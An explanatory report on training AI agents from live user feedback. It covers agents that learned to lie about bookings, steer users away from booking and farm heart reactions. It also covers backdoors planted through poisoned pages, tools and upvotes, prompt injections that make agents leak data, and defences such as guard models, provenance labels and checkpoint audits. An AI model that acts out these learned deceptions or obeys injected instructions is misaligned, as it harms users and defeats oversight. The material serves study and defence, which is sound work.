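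- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, though, it stopped the lies about successful bookings and left the agent to steer users away from booking, which the judge found harder to recognise.

In the therapy setting, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

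These results come from small models and artificial users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful behavior, and they concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would give such feedback, but it does show that if a few do, a model can learn to identify them through ordinary training. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid grader who will score it, so it can't adapt its tricks to that person, whereas a user's messages often reveal a good deal about the user.

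### What real users have shown since

Two later studies used real ratings. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model with combined rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted love reactions. They varied only the weight on the love reactions reward, then gave each version to real users.

| Weight on love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
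| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages that included "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned this association and began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, sometimes in every turn. Versions trained to earn hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Although the hearts in the training data were sincere, training on them could encourage behavior that users didn't want, because the model copied features that happened to accompany them.

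Meta had chosen hearts with some care. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. Across ten earlier models, the predicted rate of hearts also closely matched the real one, with a correlation of 0.95, but those models hadn't been trained on hearts. Once Meta trained for hearts, they still rose roughly as predicted, but helpfulness scores from a model of trained annotators' judgements fell. Accurate predictions of a reaction therefore don't show that it will still reflect the quality of the answer once a model optimises for it.

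Anthropic's data gives more direct evidence on timing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for three kinds of conversation with Anthropic's assistant Claude: those that risked leaving people with false beliefs, those in which people handed over moral judgements, and those in which they handed over personal decisions. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

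The pattern changed when users had already acted. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users can therefore like this sort of help when they read it but be disappointed after they use it. But where users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average and most of these users expressed no regret, so waiting for a later rating helps correct only the mistakes that users notice.

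Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in a separate sample. The ratings also came from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues then tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained on judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Choosing by its scores did not much change how often answers were harmful. A reward of this type seems to avoid the worst of the bias in raw ratings, but it doesn't strongly favour harmless answers.

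### Checking reactions against later outcomes

A company that makes a coding agent can check later whether users kept the agent's code. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it in A/B tests of the software around the model, along with a language model that reads users' replies. If the user pastes in an error message, the agent probably failed, and if the user moves on to the next feature, it probably succeeded.

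A user can also keep code or move on without checking the work closely. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output in sessions where it wrote nearly all the saved code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for jointly written code. Developers may have kept more because the code was closer to what they wanted or because they checked it less. Scrutiny seems to be declining. The proportion of developers on Cursor who let agents save changes without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in one month, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

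Acceptance by a project's maintainers has a similar limit. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from Claude Code, but it leaves open whether acceptance means that quality holds up over months.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Developers changed or removed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people, but the agents' lines needed corrective work, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. A reward based only on whether code survives would miss this difference. The maintenance burden of agents' code was also about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review.

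Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, showed how much such findings depend on method. They ran 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines of code, written by agents and people in 215 projects. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 cross-project analyses found that developers changed its code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only three found this after allowing for the fact that one change often affects many lines in the same project.

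Rahman and colleagues also questioned the result on bug fixes, which depends on deciding whether each later change was a repair. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while language models scored about 0.7. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no significant difference in survival, but the difference in repairs depended on how they classified the changes. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and reported agreement of 0.94 with one author's labels, though on only 100 changes.

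Whether the code survives would be a poor reward for a single edit. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same 215 projects, found that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether developers would change an agent's code than the text of the code itself. A bad edit in a file that developers rarely touch may outlast a good edit in a busy file by years.

None of these studies connects a user's first reaction to what later happens to the same code. A company with a live loop could do this by randomly assigning developers to two checkpoints, one of which earns a higher immediate reward, and counting the bug fixes, reversals and security flaws in each group's code over the next three months. By repeating this for many pairs of checkpoints, it could calculate how well the early reward predicts the later outcome, much as Meta compared predicted hearts with real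 ones. A strong relationship that persisted as training continued would support Cursor's condition. If the reward rose while repairs stayed level or increased, the results would favor the critics.

Such a test is too slow to guide each update, because at one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release about 430 versions in 90 days. Later outcomes could still show which early reactions should count in the reward. But the company would also have to scan for security flaws, because nobody reports or fixes a flaw that hasn't been discovered.

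## Can hostile websites and users be kept out of the training data?

Honest users can distort the training by accident, and attackers can do so deliberately by planting text where the agent will read it or by using accounts they control to reward bad behaviour.

### From one bad session to a lasting habit

Suppose the library's agent opens a web page about date calculations while fixing the late fee. Someone has hidden an instruction in the page to send the project's settings to an outside server. If the agent obeys, this prompt injection harms one developer in one session. She may never find out, because the tests pass and the fee is now right, so she keeps the edit and the company records a success.

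Training on the incident can teach the model to repeat it. Supervised fine-tuning and the policy gradient both act on the whole trajectory, so they reinforce the leak along with the fix. If enough such sessions enter the data, the next checkpoint will be more likely to follow similar text, whoever is using it. The attacker may also create a backdoor, harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

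*Zombie Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes an injection that ends with the session from one that survives in an agent's memory while the weights stay fixed.

Attackers can influence the model's weights in two ways. They can alter the pages, files and tools that an agent reads, even without an account with the company. They can also sign up as users, ask well-chosen questions and use the feedback channel to reward the answers they want the model to repeat.

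### Poisoned pages and tools

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent. In the main tests, the attacker wanted the agent to send private data to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared, and to work normally otherwise. They used τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and 165 WebArena tasks, in which an agent works on realistic websites. They considered three positions for the attacker.

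In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training data. On τ-bench, adding 40 bad examples to about 4,000 clean ones had no effect. With 80, the agent leaked data in 1% of tasks, and with 100, it did so in 97%. On WebArena, which had about 45,000 clean examples, the smallest number of bad examples with any effect was 225, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

In the second arrangement, a developer unknowingly starts from a model that already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained such models on thousands of clean examples. The agents got better at their tasks but still leaked data in more than 90% of τ-bench tasks and all WebArena tasks.

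Environment poisoning is the closest of the three to the live-use loop, because the attacker controls only something the agent visits. In these tests, a large "teacher" model collected trajectories and a smaller "student" model trained on them. On τ-bench, a tool that seemed to log compliance records returned a hostile instruction. On WebArena, some pages contained hidden text, and poisoned trajectories had to get through two processing steps. One language model wrote a goal to fit each trajectory, and another discarded trajectories that made little sense.

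| | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.7% |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The attack rates were measured by showing the student the same hostile text that the teacher had met, so they measure how much more readily the student obeys a known injection. The students were already fairly easy to fool. The gains in completed tasks are relative to an untrained student, so they reflect the training in general. In the direct-poisoning tests, poisoned models did about as well as models trained on clean data, so a company that checked only how many tasks its agent completes would have no reason to hold back the poisoned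 version.

An attack is easier to notice when it makes the agent fail its task. When Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A filter that keeps only successful sessions would remove most of these trajectories.

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-bench model on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing each task. (Its starting scores match those of the directly poisoned model, not the one that learned from a poisoned tool.) After three passes, task completion rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The model never produced the harmful action without the trigger, so the reward could not discourage it. Even if the trigger had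 appeared, an agent that leaked data and finished the task would have earned the full reward.

These experiments differ from a live product in several ways. The models were small, though direct poisoning worked just as well on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, although *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned data can also implant one through reinforcement learning. A live loop also has no separate teacher, since the agent that reads the hostile page is the one in training, so the attack depends on how often that agent follows injected instructions. If it follows one injection in a hundred, the attacker needs about a hundred visits for each bad trajectory.

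### Votes from an ordinary account

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. Because the attacker can't write the answers, the model must sometimes produce the bad one itself. The attacker therefore asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, so strong models can also supply the answers such an attacker needs.

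The researchers then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, including 200 supplied by the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% to 65%, depending on the attacker's prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's general ability hardly changed.

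Results were more mixed for open questions. When asked about facts without a list of options, the model mostly went back to what it had known before, giving the false answer only 16% of the time even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples. But with the original 200 examples, 60% of its answers to open programming requests contained a security flaw the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can shift a model between habits it already has more easily than it can teach a new fact. If so, insecure code is a bigger risk for a coding agent than false facts.

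The attack needs favourable conditions. The company has to train on votes without screening them, and in the main tests one user supplied a tenth of the data. The attack also depends on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report rates of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They tested votes on chat answers, not the edits users keep or undo, which coding products learn from.

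No single user supplies a tenth of the data for a popular product, so it matters whether the attack depends on the number of bad votes or on their share. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more. With 100 bad examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which the attacker's examples had to grow in proportion to the dataset.

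Their own theory suggests how both findings could be right. They analyse a simplified form of DPO in which an attacker flips some of the preference labels. Each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector no longer than 2β, where β is the constant in the DPO formula. Let g be the gradient that the honest data would produce at the model the attacker wants, which measures how hard the data pulls away from that model. The attacker has to cancel this pull, which takes at least

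‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. If β is 0.1 and g has length 20, the attacker needs at least 100. Since g is a sum over the honest examples, its length grows with the dataset when many honest users vote on the same subject. When nobody else asks about the subject, more honest data adds almost nothing to g. Rare topics would then be the weak point of a large product. The attacker's 200 votes would amount to one for every two million requests that Cursor Tab handles in a day, and nobody seems to have published a test at anything like that dilution.

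### Attacks on products in use

Attackers target the feedback that live products learn from. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes these attempts and Google's defences.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is better known but harder to interpret. Within a day of its launch in March 2016, it was posting racist and abusive messages on Twitter. According to CNN (2016), Tay picked up language from the people who talked to it, but users could also make it repeat their words on command. Some of its worst posts may therefore have involved no learning.

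Meta later looked for hostile users in conversations with its public chatbot BlenderBot 3. For *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid workers labeled a sample of messages from the public. They judged 31% of the messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

There seems to be no public record of anyone corrupting a deployed AI agent's weights through its trajectories. The nearest test on a real product is *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), which attacked OpenClaw, a personal agent, through the state it keeps between sessions and left the weights unchanged. Across four commercial models, tampering with one kind of stored state raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. The lack of reported attacks on weights is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor can stay unnoticed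 until its trigger appears.

### Honest feedback that makes injections easier

Keeping attackers out of the data may not be enough. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained OpenClaw agents on friendly simulated users, with no attacker involved. Each user asked the agent to read a document and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent for doing so. In the test, the user asked only for a summary or report of a new document, to which an attacker had added a similar task.

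With reinforcement learning, the average attack success rate rose for all three models.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The agents had learned to do whatever a document asked, when they should have done so only if the user wanted it. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B learned to create the requested file every time, whether or not the user had authorised it.

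The effect was uneven, with increases in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The training was also much narrower than real use, because every user authorised the task in the document. Wang and colleagues tested whether more variety would help, using agents that learn by saving written skills instead of updating their weights. Adding ordinary requests to read a document barely changed attack success, which was 35.0% with them and 35.8% without. The added documents contained no tasks, so they gave the agent no examples of instructions it should ignore.

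### Screening the trajectories

Research on defences has concentrated on stopping injections as they happen. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that poisoning had received less attention, and that no single defence did well on all three of protection, cost and coverage.

A first step is to screen the trajectories before training with a guard model, a language model trained to spot unsafe content. On the data from Boisvert and colleagues' environment-poisoning tests, the best guard model for web trajectories caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. The researchers count 372 poisoned examples left over, though a 69.3% detection rate implies about 381. Either number is above the 225 that had some effect in the direct-poisoning test, and the guard would have had to catch 82% to get below that. The researchers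 didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, so the comparison only suggests that the remaining examples would still have an effect.

On τ-bench, the same guard caught only 9.7%. Another caught 20.8%, but it also flagged half of the clean data, largely because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. The other two guards caught nothing in either set. Boisvert and colleagues believe the hostile text also misled the guards, since a guard has to read the injection to judge it.

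Better filters may be possible. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares training examples with one another and caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average across 19 datasets, while flagging 5.4% of clean ones. At that detection rate, only about 20 of the 1,242 web examples would remain. But these results come from multimodal datasets, and agent trajectories may not show the same patterns.

A filter also has to find the compromised steps within a trajectory. *AgentDrift* (2026) provides 12,536 synthetic trajectories with step-by-step labels that mark where an injection enters and which later actions serve the attacker. *DriftNet* (2026) describes how, in some of these trajectories, the agent continues its task and obeys the injection several steps later. A filter that checks only the action right after the injection would miss these cases. With reliable labels for each step, a company could remove the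 leak from the library trajectory and still train on the correct fee.

### Limits, labels and dropped sessions

Bursztein recommends capping how much training data any user can contribute. A cap of ten votes per user would force the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* to use 20 accounts to cast 200 votes. That makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, and Bursztein notes that limits on accounts have contributed to a black market in fake accounts. A company could also cap the number of trajectories that touch any one website. This cap would work less well on large sites where strangers can post, because the hostile text would be mixed in with thousands of harmless pages.

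Judging users by their whole record helps against careless trolls. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from a simulated group in which half the users mislabelled most of their messages. The classifier's error rate was 31% when it learned from everyone. Removing suspicious messages one at a time reduced it to 19%, and also removing users with many suspicious messages reduced it to 12%. One of their methods scores each message by

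α × (trust in the message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages).

With α = 0.5, a plausible message's score falls from 0.7 to 0.45 if the user's other messages average 0.2. The approach failed against users who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and always labelled them safe, as a patient attacker could. In that case, none of the methods beat ordinary training, and several did worse.

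Provenance labels record whether each piece of text came from the user, the company's own tools or a stranger's web page. They let a company give less weight to doubtful sources and find the affected sessions if it later discovers an attack. It may then need to go back to an earlier checkpoint, because further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. At Composer's pace, an attack that went unnoticed for 30 days would span 144 versions.

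Labels can also partly protect the agent while it works. Wang and colleagues put markers around all tool output and told the agent to act on it only with the user's permission. One agent had resisted every attack before reinforcement learning, but 95% of attacks succeeded afterward. The markers and instruction reduced that rate to 37.5%.

The strictest policy is to drop every session that touched an untrusted page. This would stop most environment poisoning but not hostile votes, and it would leave a web agent with almost nothing to learn from. Outside text also contains instructions that the agent should follow. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks for a code it has sent to the user's inbox. The policy would also drop sessions in which the agent encountered an injection and resisted it, which are the examples a company most wants to keep.

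### Penalties for obeying injections

A company can keep the bad sessions and give them a negative reward. Composer's broken tool calls showed why this can work better than discarding them. Suppose that finishing the task earns 1 and that a detector catches a share d of the sessions in which the agent obeyed an injection. If the company discards those, the rest still earn 1, and training on the raw reward keeps making obedience more likely. If the caught sessions earn −1 instead, the average reward for obeying is

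(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

This is −0.39 with the 69.3% detector, so the average update discourages obeying injections, but it is 0.58 with the 20.8% detector, so the agent still learns to obey them. The 20.8% detector also flagged half of the clean data, so the penalty would punish much legitimate work. An agent might also learn to obey only the injections that the detector misses.

Simulation avoids the detection problem because the designers know where they put each injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) sets an attacking model against a defending one and rewards whichever succeeds. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents in a simulated web and penalises them for bad outcomes under attack. A company could run this kind of training alongside its live loop to restore resistance that live feedback has weakened.

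Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the examples should include documents with embedded tasks, along with praise for the agent when it leaves those tasks alone. Adding such examples reduced attack success from 35.0% to 5.8%. This agent again learned written skills, and nobody has shown that the remedy works as well when training updates a model's weights. Overcorrection is also a risk. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a single successful injection led a defence that learns from attacks to adopt a rule so broad that it blocked legitimate requests.

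### Auditing each checkpoint

Companies can also look for damage after training. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. The method needs a sample of normal behaviour for comparison, and the available samples didn't match the tasks well enough.

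A simpler audit is to run every checkpoint on a fixed set of injections and compare the results with its predecessor's, as Bursztein advises for spam filters. This would have revealed the increases measured by Boisvert and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The audit has to happen at every release, because attack success can rise quickly. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, it jumped from 27.5% to 75.0% within eight updates. The audit can't find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test set, but a company could add pages from its own training trajectories, which would include any poisoned page and its trigger.

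Some bad data will probably get past all of these checks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee clean data, and that monitoring the deployed agent's actions is more practical. But guard models can't yet do this monitoring reliably. In Boisvert and colleagues' environment-poisoning tests, attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of tasks even with a guard model in place. Firm limits on an agent's actions apply even when an attack goes undetected. For example, blocking an agent from contacting unknown servers prevents it from leaking data to them, but an attacker could still train it to misuse permitted actions, such as deleting files or sending email.

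## Do early users stand for later ones?

Even with no attackers in the data, the people whose sessions train an agent may differ from the people who use it later. A session contributes to the reward only if someone has taken up the agent, the company may train on that person's data, and the person reacts in a way the company can score. Each condition favours some kinds of people over others, and the effects multiply. A group's weight in the reward data is proportional to

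N × s × c × r,

where N is the number of people in the group, s is the number of sessions each one runs, c is the share of those sessions that the company may use, and r is the share that produce a usable reaction. Suppose half of an agent's users are early adopters and half are newcomers, and both groups are equally willing to allow training. If the early adopters run three times as many sessions and react three times as often, they supply 90% of the reward data.

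### Acting at once or asking first

The library's developer can read a change and undo it, so she may like an agent that starts work immediately. A librarian who can't read code might prefer an agent that first asks what she wants. The invented rewards below show what happens when the mix of these two kinds of user changes.

| | Early users | Later users | Average with 90% early users | Average with 30% early users |
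|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Ask first | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

An agent trained mostly on data from early users learns to act at once. If early users later make up only 30% of all users, asking first would be better by 0.22. Acting at once and asking first do equally well when early users are two-thirds of all users.

A company that knows the future mix of users can correct for this by weighting each session by its group's future share divided by that group's share of the data. The weights are 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for early users and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for later ones. The weighted averages then match those for the future mix. Importance weights correct for old data in the same way, except that they compare versions of the model instead of groups of people.

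Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few newcomers' sessions now determine most of the result. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision. For weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw².

With 1,000 sessions, the weights add up to 900 × 1/3 + 100 × 7 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49 = 5,000. The effective sample is 1,000² / 5,000 = 200 sessions, one-fifth of the original, and random errors are about 2.2 times as large. Reweighting also can't correct for a group with no sessions in the data, and a company that has just launched an agent can only guess what the future mix will be.

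The problem is smaller if the agent can tell its users apart. An agent that acts at once for early users but asks later ones first would average 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.73 with the future mix, which is better than always acting at once or always asking first. It could learn to do this even from data that is 90% early users, given enough sessions with later ones. Sessions contain clues about which kind of user the agent is working with. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated users' expertise from transcripts, partly by how precisely they framed their directions and what they asked it to verify. But early in a session, when it has seen little of the user, an agent has to choose whether to act or ask.

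### Who takes up agents first

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with the agent built into Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Early adopters were more likely than others to take up the agent or use it actively. So were people in richer and better-educated countries, and people in knowledge-intensive fields such as technology, finance and academia. Of the 90 kinds of task, 10 made up 55% of requests, and courses and shopping for goods accounted for 22%.

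Other agents have attracted different early users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that personal tasks made up 55% of requests to Comet's agent, while software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through Anthropic's public API. No other field accounted for more than a few percent of those calls. A company therefore can't use another company's estimate of how its early users differ from later ones.

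Heavy users also supply a disproportionate share of the data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of OpenAI's agent Codex with use of ChatGPT. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output tokens but 88.3% of the group's total. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. A company that samples sessions or tokens at random will learn mostly from the few people who already delegate a lot of work.

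Surveys suggest that many people have yet to become regular users of AI. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026, while 53% used it at least a few times a year. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), based on another Gallup survey, found that people who use AI at work are more likely to already hold good jobs. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Frequent users' records may therefore cover some parts of a job much better than others.

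AI use varies just as much among businesses. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Gallup and Census figures cover all kinds of AI, so agent users are probably an even narrower group.

Adoption is uneven even within one profession at one company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could use Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal. Engineers were most likely to try it if their colleagues did. When more than a quarter of the people under an engineer's manager's manager used it, the engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none did.

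The engineers most likely to try the agent were not always the most likely to keep using it. Those who had used the older Copilot in their code editor on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new agent than those who had never used the older tool, but lower odds of staying with the agent. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had created none. Data from the first and third weeks of a launch may therefore represent different kinds of engineers.

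Open-source projects also vary in how much they use agents. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 pull requests written with agents in 2,361 projects. A fairly small subset of projects accounted for the intensive use, and participation was highest in projects with one to five contributors. This data covers single-maintainer projects like the library's fee program well, but covers programs with hundreds of contributors and strict conventions poorly.

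These differences may shrink as more people adopt agents. Anthropic's (2026) March report on Claude use found that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of those in its chat product between November 2025 and February 2026. Over the same period, the combined share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. The tasks with the longest-standing users included AI research and managing code versions. Writing haikus and checking sports scores were among those with the newest users.

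Evidence conflicts on whether countries with low AI use are catching up. The 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%, but OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* describes countries with low early adoption as gradually catching up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that most of what researchers know comes from American platforms, with little evidence on Chinese ones.

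The mix of users can also change within weeks. At OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April, it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. A company that retrains every few hours would start learning from such newcomers almost as soon as they arrived, which is an advantage over training once on a fixed dataset. But the newcomers' first impressions would still come from an agent trained on other people's use.

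### Whose sessions count

GitHub built the first models for its coding assistant from public code and hand-written examples, then added data from Microsoft employees' use of the assistant. GitHub reports that this increased the rate at which users accepted suggestions in several programming languages. In April 2026, it extended the programme to the public on its individual plans, to improve the model "for a more diverse range of use cases". This reason implies that the employees' data did not cover everything the assistant's users do, though GitHub doesn't call that data inadequate.

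Employees of AI companies can be especially unusual users. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more Codex agents simultaneously at least once, while 67.4% of users with organisational accounts elsewhere never ran two at once. An agent trained only on these employees' sessions would have many examples of people supervising several agents and few of people watching just one.

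GitHub's wider pool still excludes business customers and anyone who has opted out, and these users may account for a large part of the work agents do. In Johnston and colleagues' data, 17.3% of active organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of active individual users. If Copilot's customers follow a similar pattern, its training data omits the accounts on which people are most likely to use agents, along with the large private programs that businesses maintain.

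Outsiders also know little about how people who opt out differ from those who don't, partly because research can be limited to users who allow training on their data. Johnston and colleagues estimated the difficulty of Codex tasks from a small sample of individual users who had given that permission. In that sample, the share of people who set at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample can't show whether people who opted out were setting similar tasks.

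### Who reacts, and how

Novices and experienced users react differently when an agent struggles. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and the agent had written no code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

If a company discards abandoned sessions because it can't interpret them, it will underestimate how badly the agent serves novices. In troubled sessions, novices achieved at least partial success 60% of the time, and users with intermediate or greater expertise about 80% of the time. Leaving out the abandoned sessions would raise these rates to about 74% and 85% and shrink the gap from 20 points to 11. Counting every closed window as a failure would avoid this error but would penalise some successes, as with interruptions.

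Experience also changes the meaning of other signals. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of the agent's turns, and experienced users about 9%. It also reports Anthropic's explanation that new users tend to approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A reward that treats interruptions as complaints would therefore make experienced users look less satisfied than new ones, and would miss objections that new users express by refusing an action.

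Some users may also give praise more readily than others. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in Anthropic's coding sessions, but Anthropic cautions that they may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. Managers also made up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's (2026) survey of Claude users, though management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. This is only weak evidence that managers answer more readily, because they also use Claude for other work.

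### How an agent changes its own users

An agent also affects who uses it next and what they ask for. In their survey of reinforcement learning, Gazi and colleagues give the example of health apps that learn when to send advice. Badly timed advice can lead people to remove the app, and each new deployment may reach people unlike those in the last one.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction*. Prediction is performative when releasing a model changes the data that the model will later meet. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with weights θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on an example z. Weights θ* are performatively stable if they minimise the average loss on the data they themselves produce:

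θ* = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ*).

If a company retrains on the newest data until the weights stop changing, it has reached a stable point. The performatively optimal weights are those that minimise the average loss on D(θ), the data that results from releasing a model with weights θ. A stable model may not be optimal, because it is the best model only for the users it has, and a different model might have attracted or kept users whom it could serve better.

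Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and the data doesn't change too much when the weights change. The precise condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the weights, γ is how steeply the bowl curves and β is its smoothness. The stable point is then also close to the optimal one. The loss of a large language model isn't convex, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent.

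The choice between acting and asking shows what can go wrong without that guarantee. Suppose that 70% of an agent's first users are early users, that nobody new arrives, and that each person's chance of staying equals the reward. Acting at once earns an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.63 for asking, so the agent acts at once. After one round, 80% of the early users remain but only 30% of the later ones, so early users now make up 86% of those left. The average reward rises to 0.73, although the agent behaves as before and more than a third of its users have left.

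If 60% of early users belong to the first group, asking first wins by 0.64 to 0.60. The group's share then falls to 56%, and asking first stays ahead. Both habits are stable, and a difference of ten percentage points in the launch audience decides which one the agent learns. A steady supply of new users would weaken this effect, unless the newcomers were all like the people who stayed.

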